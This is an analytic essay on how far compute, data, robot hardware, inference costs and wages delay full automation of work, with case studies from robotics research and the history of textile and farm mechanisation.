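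### Messy jobs

In their book *Messy Jobs*, the economists Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics and Jin Li and Yanhui Wu of the University of Hong Kong argue that the last jobs to be automated will be those whose tasks are hardest to separate. They think a job's difficulty gives it little protection, according to *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026). Garicano's example is chess, which fits Moravec's paradox that tasks hard for people can be easy for computers.

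The economists call a job "clean" if it consists of a single task that someone does repeatedly and can verify, and "messy" if its tasks depend on one another. A bank manager who looks after small businesses, for example, has to research each client's finances, which AI does well, but uses that research in meetings where the client's trust and circumstances also matter. Their test for a messy job is whether removing one task makes the rest unworkable. Radiology meets it because radiologists, besides reading scans, take responsibility for diagnoses, discuss treatment with colleagues and patients, and train others.

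Garicano gives truck driving as an example of a clean job, meaning one that consists of a single task, because other people load the truck and plan the route. He thinks regulation is the main protection such jobs have from automation. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones suggests that he underestimates how hard the driving itself is to automate, because a single task can still have many edge cases.

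The argument is more convincing about how companies use AI than about what the technology can do. Garicano and the economist Paul Heaton studied US police departments that adopted computerised crime mapping in the 1990s and 2000s. Departments that only installed the computers saw no improvement in crime rates or in the number of crimes they solved. The gains came in departments that also held commanders accountable for results and changed how they deployed officers.

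If tightly linked tasks are common, they may narrow the compute gap. AI that can analyse a client's finances but can't handle the meeting may not be worth using for the analysis alone, in which case it can't "readily" do that task in Davidson's sense. Companies would have to wait for AI that could do most of the job, which would raise the compute needed for 20 percent AI. The compute needed for full automation would stay the same, because AI that could do every task, including the coordination between them, could take over the whole job. The bank manager's job could then last through many advances in AI and still disappear soon after AI took over its first tasks. Davidson gave the difficulty of automating only part of a job as one reason for a smaller gap.

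## Skilled physical work and whether it needs more compute or more data

Autor gives cracking an egg as an example of tacit skill. Unlike with judging a research proposal, anyone can see at once whether it went well, so unclear feedback can't explain why robots are still bad at most manual work. Robots may instead lack training compute, data or good hands, or they may cost too much. Of these, only a lack of compute clearly counts toward Davidson's gap.

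### How robots learn to move

Factory robots have traditionally repeated movements that engineers programmed. Newer robots mostly learn by imitation. A person demonstrates a task, often by steering the robot remotely, while the system records camera images and the movements. A model then learns to predict the demonstrator's next movement from the images. Because steering a robot is slow, some teams instead have people demonstrate tasks with hand-held or wearable pincers, or film people's hands with head-mounted cameras.

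Robots can also learn by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. This can make them better than their demonstrators, but failed attempts take time and break things. Developers therefore run many of the attempts in simulation, where more compute allows more practice. Simulators reproduce friction and soft materials imperfectly, so some of what a robot learns there fails in the real world.

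Many recent systems are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), a model already trained on images and text processes the camera images and instruction ten times a second, and another part of the system turns its output into motion. The paper describes the training data as a pyramid, with plentiful general data at the base and scarce recordings from the robot itself at the top.

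### What a scaling law would mean for robots

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how much a model improves as developers add data, parameters or compute. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published by a robotics company in November 2025, fits a power law like the earlier one for rare errors, with data in place of compute:

error = (D_c ÷ D)^α

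where D is the amount of training data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. Other teams report a log-linear law, in which each tenfold increase in data subtracts the same amount from the error instead of dividing it by the same factor. A log-linear law must eventually break down, because the error can't fall below zero.

With a reliable scaling law, a robotics company could estimate what another million hours of data would achieve before paying for it, as language-model developers do with text and chips. But these laws usually measure error as the difference between the movement a model predicts and the one a person made. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that this error often did not correlate with how well a robot performed in the real world. A scaling law for data also doesn't show how much compute a skill needs.

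### Variety matters more than repetition

The same study measured real performance in more than 15,000 robot trials, after collecting over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers. For two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, it trained models on between one and 32 objects or locations and tested them only with objects or in locations they had not seen.

Performance rose roughly as a power law with the number of objects and locations. More demonstrations in the same location soon stopped helping, and using half of the demonstrations worked about as well as using all of them. Four people then collected 50 demonstrations in each of 32 locations, with a different object in each, for two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. This took them an afternoon, or about one person-day per task, and the robots succeeded about 90 percent of the time in eight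 new locations.

Data for one simple skill can therefore be easy to collect. But each of these models could do only one task, and the researchers did not study the ability to take on new tasks because they thought this would require data from thousands of tasks.

Videos of people working may supply that breadth. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video filmed from the wearer's viewpoint. Prediction error followed a log-linear law almost perfectly, though the fit used only five dataset sizes. *HumanScale* (2026) found a similar law between 100 and 5,000 hours and attributed the gains to the new objects, skills and places that came with each increase. In *EgoStudy* (2026), detailed captions and recordings of complete activities also improved transfer from people to robots.

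*Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often robots completed tasks after their models had trained on 100 to 50,000 hours of video. Success in unfamiliar simulated conditions rose log-linearly with the hours of video, and it rose faster when the extra hours included new tasks and scenes. The team also tested real robots with a different tablecloth and lighting. A model trained on all 50,000 hours before it learned from robot demonstrations succeeded 67.5 percent of the time across four tasks, compared with 2.5 percent for one not trained on the video.

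Robots did much worse at tasks they hadn't been specifically trained to do. When Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data, average success across 20 real-world tasks rose from 20 to 30.5 percent. If every further fourfold increase in data added the same 10.5 points, reaching 90 percent would take about 190 million hours, or a year's work by 95,000 people wearing cameras. Two data points can't support a forecast, and an hour of human video isn't equivalent to an hour of robot data. Still, the estimate suggests that a lack of data could be a large but temporary obstacle.

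### Larger models and better training

Generalist trained GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving as training continued, while models with six or seven billion kept improving. Researchers had previously seen language models stall at around ten million parameters. Generalist relates this to Moravec's paradox and suggests that physical common sense may require more compute before it appears at all.

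*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) gives another reason to expect high compute requirements. Across 34 studies of model size, the average scaling exponent was −0.246 (95 percent confidence interval −0.337 to −0.155). At that average, cutting error tenfold requires a model about 12,000 times larger. At the ends of the interval, the model would have to be about 900 times or almost three million times larger.

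These exponents apply when developers enlarge a model and change little else, but recent progress has involved changing more than model size. In April 2026, Generalist introduced GEN-1, which it trained on more than 500,000 hours of data from people using wearable devices. With about one hour of robot data for each task, GEN-1 averaged a 99 percent success rate on tasks that included folding boxes and servicing robot vacuums. GEN-0 averaged 64 percent on the same tasks, and a version without the initial training averaged 19 percent.

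The failure rate fell from 36 percent to 1 percent in five months, while the dataset roughly doubled. Generalist also used more compute, and it partly credits better training methods, including reinforcement learning. The company chose the tasks, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach 99 percent success on every task it has tried.

Generalist's next model needed even less data for each new task. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports tests on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money from a wallet. After one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, the model succeeded 59 percent of the time. After ten small updates using five minutes of data, it succeeded 83 percent of the time. The model had been training for more than eight months and was still improving. If this trend continues, most of the compute and data needed for a physical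 skill will go into training that all skills share.

### Whether compute or data is scarcer

Generalist gives its training compute only in relative terms, but it can be roughly estimated by assuming 1,000 tokens per second of recording, one pass through the data, and six operations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on 270,000 hours would then use about 4 × 10²² FLOP, and Grok 4 used around 12,000 times as much. If the estimate is ten times too low, the ratio is still more than 1,000.

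Robot models also have much less data than language models, which could learn from trillions of words already online, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. GEN-1 was trained on half a million hours of data, about as many hours as four 20-year-olds have been awake in total.

Data looks scarcer than compute, although Generalist declared in 2025 that robotics was "no longer limited by data", and its small models did stall when given more data than they could use. A well-funded company could buy thousands of times more compute than GEN-0 appears to have used, but not a dataset large enough to match. If robot models' data needs grew with compute at the rate Waymo found for driving models, 10,000 times more compute would require about 58 times more data, or nearly 16 million hours. Gathering that much would take about 30 years at Generalist's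 late-2025 rate of 10,000 hours a week.

Data collection is speeding up, however. Ma and colleagues cite Dyna-2, a system trained on one million hours of human video. Employers could gather far more if staff agreed to wear cameras during ordinary work.

### General models as robot controllers

Some of the missing robot data may be unnecessary if general training teaches a model enough about the physical world. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose each movement of two simulated robot arms, without giving it any robot-specific training. Ordinary software converted its choices into motor commands. Its success rate averaged 22.5 percent across 2,100 trials of 42 tasks. The best of the 40 specialised robot models on the benchmark's public leaderboard averaged 19.3 percent, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 averaged 6.9 percent. GPT-5.5,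 an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.9 percent with the same set-up as Astra.

The jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra shows that developers of general models can make large gains in robot control. OpenAI has not disclosed enough to determine whether the gains came from more compute, better methods or training data that resembled robot work.

Astra was also much better at understanding tasks than at carrying them out precisely. It succeeded at 31 percent of the open-ended tasks, while none of the nine best specialised models reached 5 percent. On tasks that required precision, it succeeded 4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the best specialised model. In one task, it knocked over a tower of blocks while reaching for the next one.

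Other tests found the same split. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) tested Astra on tasks that required it to remember earlier events. Astra completed 92.1 percent of them, compared with 90.5 percent reported for people, who used a different control system. But in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), Astra succeeded only 11.1 percent of the time on simulated tasks designed around exact alignment and combined turning and sliding movements. On real robots it succeeded 40 percent of the time, and long pauses for reasoning made it slow. A pilot test in *VICTR* (2026) found that Astra planned well but specialised models still executed movements better.

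General models can also misread their surroundings. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in everyday situations designed to expose failures. The models nearly always behaved well when the situation was described in text, but often misunderstood it when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

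Developers can combine the two kinds of training by starting with a general model and training it further on robot data. *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) did this with more than 5,000 hours of robot data, and the model could attempt new tasks while keeping most of its general abilities. If this works at a larger scale, robots will benefit from training runs that developers have already paid for, and physical work will add less to the compute gap than it would if each robot model were trained from scratch.

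AI can also do some of the engineering. In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to a robot dog unaided. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 could complete the tasks that human teams had managed, and did so about 20 times faster than the fastest team. Much of that work was programming, though, and the paper stresses that robotics is far from solved.

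### Anthropic's robot exposure index

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do about three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs. These tasks take up 34 percent of all working hours. But robots cost less than people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks.

The index covers about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations, weighted by working time. It counts a task as within robots' abilities even if they can do it only in surroundings built for them, such as an assembly line. It has separate categories for tasks they can do in orderly places shared with people, such as warehouses, and in unpredictable places, such as streets. Because the index's standard is generous, the figure of three-quarters can be compatible with Rivière and Denain's finding that most handling and assembly was still confined to the laboratory. Driving and warehouse jobs rank high, while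 nursing and general repair rank low because robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled surroundings.

Anthropic estimated how much a robot would cost per year to do the same amount of work as a person, including installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. If robot prices keep falling by about 3 percent a year, robots will take 40 years to become cheaper than people for 10 percent of tasks. By then, prices would have fallen by about 70 percent.

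Part of this cost comes from abilities that robots lack. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026) reports that a robot with a camera can weld, but automating a welder's whole job would cost about five times as much as employing a person. The job also includes moving large parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the result, which require extra equipment. A single robot that could do all of this would spread its price over more work, and a more reliable one would need less supervision. Better AI could therefore lower the cost even if motors and sensors stayed just as expensive.

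Anthropic also estimates that each year over the past 50 years, robots became able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, they would take about 34 years to become able to do half of what remains. This constant rate resembles Korinek and Suh's Pareto tail. But most of those 50 years came before robots could learn from large datasets, so the average is a poor guide to the next decade.

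Nakamura (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, explains that Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to assess what jobs involve, how long tasks take, what robots can do and what they cost. None of these figures comes from workplace measurements. In some cases, Anthropic inferred an ability from an example of similar work. A language model may overrate robots if it relies on companies' promotional claims, and it may miss practical difficulties that nobody has written down.

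The cost figure is especially sensitive to error. 최 reports that a 20 percent fall in robot prices would raise the share of working hours for which robots are cheaper from 0.3 to 0.8 percent, so an error of that size in the cost estimates could change the result almost threefold. The broader finding that robots are too expensive for nearly all work would still hold.

### Which barriers widen the compute gap

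Robots' hands and sense of touch are a separate obstacle from compute and data. Ma and colleagues convert video of people into eight numbers per hand at each moment, seven for the wrist's position and orientation and one for how far the hand is open. This suits a robot with pincers but discards most of what individual fingers do. Video also doesn't record how hard a person squeezes. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Astra could use touch sensors to correct its movements, so software can benefit from better hardware. But training can't add a sensor that the robot lacks.

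| Barrier | Evidence | Effect on Davidson's compute gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Small models stall, but robot models appear to use over a thousand times less compute than the largest language models | Widens it if physical skills need more compute than the hardest desk work |
| Data | Success depends on the variety of objects, places and tasks | Widens it only if developers can replace recordings with simulation or more general training |
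| Hands and touch | Robots lack human dexterity, and most recordings leave out force | None |
| Price | Robots are cheaper than people for 0.3 percent of job tasks | None |

Davidson counts perception and control as cognitive work, so the first two barriers could matter a lot. We can't infer much from robots' present failures about how much compute they need, because nobody appears to have trained a robot model with anything like the compute of a leading language model. If 10,000 times GEN-0's estimated compute were enough, the run would take about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4 used. Physical work would then add nothing to the gap, if the data existed. If it took ten million times GEN-0's compute, the run would need 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 800 times Grok 4's total, and physical work could well determine where the gap ends.

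If "the economy" means only mental work that people can do at a computer, none of the four barriers applies. This definition excludes physical tasks, which take up 46 percent of US working hours in Anthropic's index. The gap would then depend on the hardest desk work, such as long projects and judgment without clear feedback. If "the economy" includes all paid work, both mental and physical, full automation could arrive decades after the last training run it needs, because someone still has to build the robots and sell them for less than the cost of a worker.

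## Inference compute as a hidden part of the cost

AI that does desk work needs no robot, but it still costs money to run. Davidson's compute gap leaves out this cost because it includes only training compute. Whether anyone uses AI for the hardest tasks could depend on this cost.

### Davidson's ten dollars an hour

Davidson deliberately set running costs aside. When he wrote the *Takeoff speeds report*, an A100, then a common AI chip, rented for $1 an hour and performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Ten of these chips would match the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for $10 an hour. He expected compute to keep getting cheaper and concluded that once AI could do a task, it would do it for less than a person's wage.

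Davidson's footnote to this argument contains two caveats. If AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy, demand for chips could push their price back up, and chip supply would then limit how many AI systems can run. The first AI able to do a valuable task might also be very expensive to run. In that case, he thought it would be more meaningful to track when automating the task becomes profitable than when AI can first do it.

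The $10 figure also assumes that AI needs about as much computation as a brain for the same work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows how a moderate hourly cost can still produce a large bill. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 hours in total, or about 440 working years. The $6.5 million estimate would then come to about $7 per agent-hour, which is below Davidson's figure.

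### Ways to spend more on a task

A model can use more computation by reasoning for longer, since every extra token it writes requires another pass through the model. It can also make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success and a program can recognise a correct answer, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one correct answer, and 460 give 99 percent. Without a reliable check, the model may produce the right answer and then choose a wrong one. A third option is to run a team of agents that divide the work and build on one another's results.

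Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 stopped improving once they used more computation on a task than they had used on any task in training. A model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task, for example, would not have done better with a million. Tillman thinks developers began to overcome this limit only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. The limit should be easier to overcome in mathematics or software security, where a model can recognise small steps forward. Extra inference may therefore help less with judgment tasks in which good attempts are hard to tell from bad ones.

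A model's ability to use extra tokens may also improve separately from its ability to predict text. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers proposed this in December 2026 to explain a mismatch in recent data. OpenAI's prediction errors began falling much faster in early 2026, but two broad indices of AI capability showed no matching change. Models can use output tokens flexibly on these indices, so better use of tokens could have raised scores in earlier years, when prediction improved little. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic likewise wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased capability while barely changing prediction error. If Kaplan and the METR researchers are right, forecasts based on prediction error alone will miss part of a model's ability to do hard tasks.

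### The exchange rate between training and inference

Extra inference can raise performance, so it can replace some training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats a rule of thumb that Villalobos and Atkinson proposed in 2023. Each technique they studied saves about one order of magnitude of compute in either training or inference but requires somewhat more than one additional order of magnitude in the other. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a similar estimate, that one order of magnitude more inference often improves performance as much as 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude more compute in initial training.

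Results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, roughly agree. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models trained with about 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. To score 70 percent, the first needed 1.6 million tokens and the second needed 111,300, a 14-fold difference. The difference in inference compute may be smaller, because models trained with less compute are usually smaller and use less compute per token. If the first model had about a third as many parameters as the second, as common scaling recipes suggest, it used about five times as much inference compute.

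Epoch AI notes that training and inference compute can often substitute for each other over only a few orders of magnitude. The range is widest for tasks such as formal proofs, where answers are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm. For these tasks, up to six orders of magnitude of extra inference can be useful.

The width of the compute gap therefore depends on how much inference compute forecasters let AI use on each task. Suppose full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP of training with ordinary inference and 10³⁵ with a hundred times more inference. That would narrow Davidson's gap from four orders of magnitude to three, but only if AI that can automate 20 percent of tasks still took 10³² FLOP to train. If the extra inference also cut that training requirement by a factor of ten, the gap would stay at four orders of magnitude.

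### When extra inference beats a wage

Suppose a hard task takes a person a day and earns them $400. A model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP can do it for $12. A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP can do it too, but needs a hundred times more inference, which costs $1,200. This is a worse exchange than the rule of thumb suggests. In general, the cheaper-to-train model beats the wage only if

100 × cost of inference with the larger model < wage for the task

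so the larger model would have to cost less than 1 percent of the wage. At $12, or 3 percent, it doesn't. The price of inference must fall threefold before an employer would choose the smaller model over a person.

If the price of inference halves every year, this takes about 19 months. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, developers can run the larger training run after two years. Extra inference then makes the task possible two years early but profitable only about five months early. If the price of inference falls tenfold a year instead, the task becomes profitable about 18 months early.

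At Davidson's price of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the larger training run costs $25 billion more. It saves $1,188 per task, so it pays for itself after about 21 million tasks, a year's work for 84,000 people. Heavy inference therefore suits work that few people do, while common work justifies more training. In practice, a single training run serves many kinds of work, so a rare task may benefit from a large model built for other reasons.

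### What AI has cost per task

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 showed how expensive extra inference could be. It was tested on the original ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. With six attempts per puzzle, it scored 75.7 percent at a cost of about $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5 percent, and ARC Prize, which runs the test, later put the cost at around $4,500 per puzzle. The extra attempts roughly halved the failure rate but made the run 172 times as expensive. A person could solve a puzzle for about $5.

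Longer work in 2026 could be much cheaper relative to wages. In METR's data on software tasks, a typical successful run near a model's 50 percent time horizon cost about 3 percent of what a person would charge.

Toby Ord asked whether the hourly cost of agents rises as they take on longer tasks. If it does, a model with a long time horizon might be too expensive to use on tasks of that length. He estimated from METR's charts that GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its full 1.5-hour horizon.

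Ord divided the spending limit for each task by the model's time horizon. This can overstate the cost, because a model's horizon partly depends on its successes on much longer tasks, and the spending limit has to be high enough for those too. METR's chart also used o1's rates for GPT-5 and o3, although o1 was unusually expensive. In METR's records of individual runs, GPT-5's successes on one- to two-hour tasks cost a median of $1.29, and successful runs on longer tasks were no more expensive relative to human labour. The time horizon still doubled about every three months when the analysis excluded successes that cost more than 1/32 of the human price.

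These records resolve much of Ord's concern about the trend but are less informative about the hardest tasks. Models tend to succeed on the long tasks that are cheap for them, and nobody knows how much it would have cost them to complete the tasks they failed. METR's November 2026 update also found that agents did somewhat worse on costlier tasks.

Research gives a clearer example of a model reaching the limit of what extra spending can do. METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy until spending reaches that budget, after which the person is. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 percent improvement.

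METR then ran agents on the problem six times, spending more than $10,000. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1 and 1.5 percent respectively, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens alone would not have saved much. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would cut costs considerably but probably would not let the agents find larger improvements.

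METR compares an agent to an apple picker who can reach only the low branches. The picker may be faster than a person at first, but paying it to continue doesn't help once those branches are bare. Such a limit would explain why agents have often beaten people on small budgets and lost on large ones. It also suggests that some hard tasks need a better model, however much a company spends on inference.

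Better models have arrived since METR's test, which did not include Opus 5. In July 2026, Opus 5 led the harder ARC-AGI-3 test, which places a model in unfamiliar games without instructions. It scored 30.2 percent, while Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5 percent. The Decoder reports that the ARC Prize team credited the improvement to better logical reasoning, but the scores alone don't show how much either model spent per game.

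### Falling prices

The cost of reaching a given level of ability has also fallen quickly. One year after o3's result, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent on the original ARC-AGI puzzles for under $12 each, a nearly 400-fold reduction. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold.

At that median rate, the price would fall a hundredfold in about 14 months, enough to offset the cost of the extra inference in the worked example. The fastest declines may not apply to the hardest work, because developers can train models on problems that resemble a well-known benchmark. Prices also start to fall only after some model reaches the required ability. Even so, if AI can do a task at a hundred times the affordable cost, the remaining delay is more likely to be a few years than several decades.

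### Wages and the cost of replicating a worker

Inference costs also affect what people earn. In Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, the amount of each kind of work that gets done is

work done = human labour + compute ÷ α

where α is the compute needed to replicate one unit of human work. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every task and that the supply of compute grows without limit. In the long run, no worker can earn more than

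wage cap = A × α_max

where A is the value of what one unit of compute produces, and α_max is the compute needed to replicate the most demanding work that the person can do. An employer who had to pay more than this would buy compute instead.

On Davidson's figures, a worker whom AI could replicate with 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could earn at most $10 an hour. If the worker's hardest task took a hundred times more computation, the cap would be $1,000 an hour. High inference costs can therefore protect wages even after AI can do all the work. People would then do best by specialising in whatever saves the most compute.

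Restrepo divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Compute eventually takes over all the bottlenecks, although people may still work alongside it. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human because the large supply of available workers keeps wages too low to justify using compute. Since compute keeps growing while the number of workers stays limited, labour's share of income falls to zero, though wages do not.

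This result is about the distant future. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ FLOP per second and the brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so present capacity would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. He cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

Bara gives physical tasks a much larger α. In his numerical example, replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹. With compute growing about 22 percent a year, machines can take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years, but people keep the physical work, and about half of all income, for another eight decades.

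Bara assumes this difference in compute based on rough estimates for language models and robots, and calls for empirical work on the true ratio. His figure for cognitive work looks far too low. At 10¹² FLOP per token, the assumption used earlier for the mathematical models, 10¹⁴ FLOP is enough for only 100 tokens, very little for an hour of skilled work. His figure for physical work may be too high. A seven-billion-parameter robot model that processes 1,000 tokens a second uses about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP an hour, 20,000 times less than Bara assumes, though today's robot models can do only a small part of physical work.

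The long delay also depends on the example's assumptions that compute starts unrealistically low and grows slowly. If the world starts with 10²² FLOP per second, machines could take over Bara's physical work in about six years, even if compute grows at 22 percent a year. But his example covers only 500,000 full-time workers. Replacing a billion full-time workers, with the same compute per hour of work, would take about 44 years.

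### One worker or every worker

Davidson distinguishes what AI "can perform" from what it "could fully automate". If AI can do half of all cognitive tasks but there are only enough chips to run one copy, it can perform those tasks but not fully automate them. Fully automating emails would require enough AI to write more than the world's workers do now, perhaps a billion a day. The requirement can also grow, because people who no longer write emails may move into programming, leaving more programming for AI to take over later.

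Chip supply hardly affects whether AI can do something once. A company can run thousands of agents for a few days to prove a theorem, then use the chips for something else. But to replace every worker in an occupation, it needs the chips all the time. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if better performance requires more inference, developers can run fewer copies of each new model at once, and the first human-level systems will cost more.

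With 10²² FLOP per second, the world could run roughly ten million AI workers at Davidson's figure of 10¹⁵ each. Running around the clock, they would do about as much work as 42 million people working 40 hours a week. Replacing all the cognitive labour of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would take about 83 times as much capacity.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. If either rate continued and all the capacity went to replacing workers, closing the shortfall would take this long:

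| Inference needed | At 2.6-fold growth | At 4.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-level compute for all work | 4.6 years | 2.9 years |
| A hundred times more for 1 percent of work | 5.3 years | 3.3 years |
| A hundred times more for all work | 9.4 years | 5.9 years |

A thin tail of tasks that need very large amounts of inference compute delays full automation by only a few months, because so few people do them. A broad group of tasks that need a lot of compute, such as all physical work in Bara's model, could add years. These estimates are probably too low, because developers also need chips for training and experiments, and people will want AI for things nobody does now.

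More training can relieve some of the shortage. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that uses 10²⁶ FLOP for training and another 10²⁶ for inference. A developer could double output by running twice as many copies, or by doubling the training compute so that the model does twice as much with the same inference. Either choice brings the total to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If chips remain scarce, companies will use them first where they save the most in wages per unit of compute. People could then keep doing tasks that pay little and need a lot of inference long after AI can do them.

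## Whether the tasks left over from past automation were the hardest to mechanize

People have often kept doing a job for decades after someone invented a machine for it, and low pay is only one of the reasons. This history lets us test one idea behind the long-tail argument, that machines take over the technically hardest tasks last.

Jones and Tonetti state the basic condition in their model of automation. A firm uses a machine for a task when

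cost of the machine ÷ machine's output < wage ÷ worker's output

People may have kept a task because the machine for it worked badly, or because labour was so cheap that even a good machine wasn't worth using. The task was technically hard only if no machine could do it well. To find out why people kept it, we need to know whether a working machine existed, when it became cheaper than labour, and what delayed its use after that.

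Low wages can make it difficult to judge whether the tasks left over were the hardest to mechanize. The economic historian Robert Allen argues, according to a review of his book by The Roots of Progress, that inventing labour-saving machines in the British Industrial Revolution was profitable only where labour was expensive and energy and capital were cheap. If he is right, some tasks may have looked impossible to mechanize because nobody had good reason to pay for the research.

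### Spinning, weaving and sewing

British inventors mechanized cotton spinning in the 1760s and 1770s. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but it needed decades of improvement. By 1860 the power loom had almost completely replaced the hand loom in America, according to *The Draper Loom in New England Textiles, 1894–1914* (2011).

Power looms still needed people. Around 1880 a weaver typically looked after six of them, because each one needed attention at least once every eight minutes. Inventors reduced this work by tackling small tasks one at a time, such as replacing empty bobbins or dealing with broken threads.

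The economist James Bessen calculates that the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth fell by 98 percent during the 19th century. Yet Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, points out that the number of weavers grew because cheaper cloth sold so well. Output must therefore have risen more than fiftyfold. Machines were only part of the reason each yard took less labour. Bessen (2012), in the earlier *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?*, found that much of the growth in output per hour came from better workers.

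The sewing machine mechanized the stitch in the 19th century, but people still had to pick up the cloth, smooth it, line it up and feed it in. This handling is hard to automate because cloth bunches and stretches, so a robot has to keep adjusting its grip. Sewing typically employs 30 to 50 percent of the workforce in clothing production, according to Fibre2Fashion's *Apparel machinery getting to the final stitch*. The Business of Fashion reports that SoftWear Automation announced a robotic T-shirt factory and then stalled because it could not handle knitted fabric, which its chief executive described as complex even though the garment is simple.

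Robots began to do some of this handling in 2026. On one Chinese shirt line, seven robots working with automatic cutting and delivery equipment cut the number of workers from 40 to 12, according to the manufacturer's figures in 易 (2026), *被“00后”抛弃的流水线，正在押注机器人*. The robots pick up common fabrics successfully 93 to 99 percent of the time, but they struggle with mesh. A model trained on one material or style may not work on another.

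The clothing company Peacebird is trying out eight of the same robots on cuffs, collars and plackets. 叶 (2026), in *时装厂来了机器人裁缝*, reports that the robots work at 50 to 70 percent of human speed. These jobs belong to the simplest of three classes of sewing, and that class makes up more than 70 percent of the work. The hardest class makes up about a tenth and includes sewing in zips. Sewing therefore seems to have its own tail of hard tasks, and robots have only started on the easy tasks.

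Sewing fits the idea that the hardest tasks are automated last. Clothing companies also had less reason to pay for automation research because they could move production to countries with low wages. But SoftWear Automation did try to automate sewing, and failed because of the fabric.

### Grain, cotton and soft fruit

Farming employed 40 percent of American workers at the start of the 20th century and employs less than 2 percent today, according to Deming, Ong and Summers (2024). Farmers mechanized different crops at very different times. Cyrus McCormick patented his mechanical reaper for grain in 1834, and one combine harvester now replaces dozens of workers.

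Cotton picking took much longer to mechanize. Inventors patented a picking machine in 1850, but no such machine succeeded commercially until the 1940s. Cotton bolls open at different times, and the machine has to pull out the fibre without taking too much of the plant. Machines picked less than a tenth of the American crop around 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970. Most of the delay came from the difficulty of building a machine that worked, though cheap labour and small farms slowed its spread afterwards.

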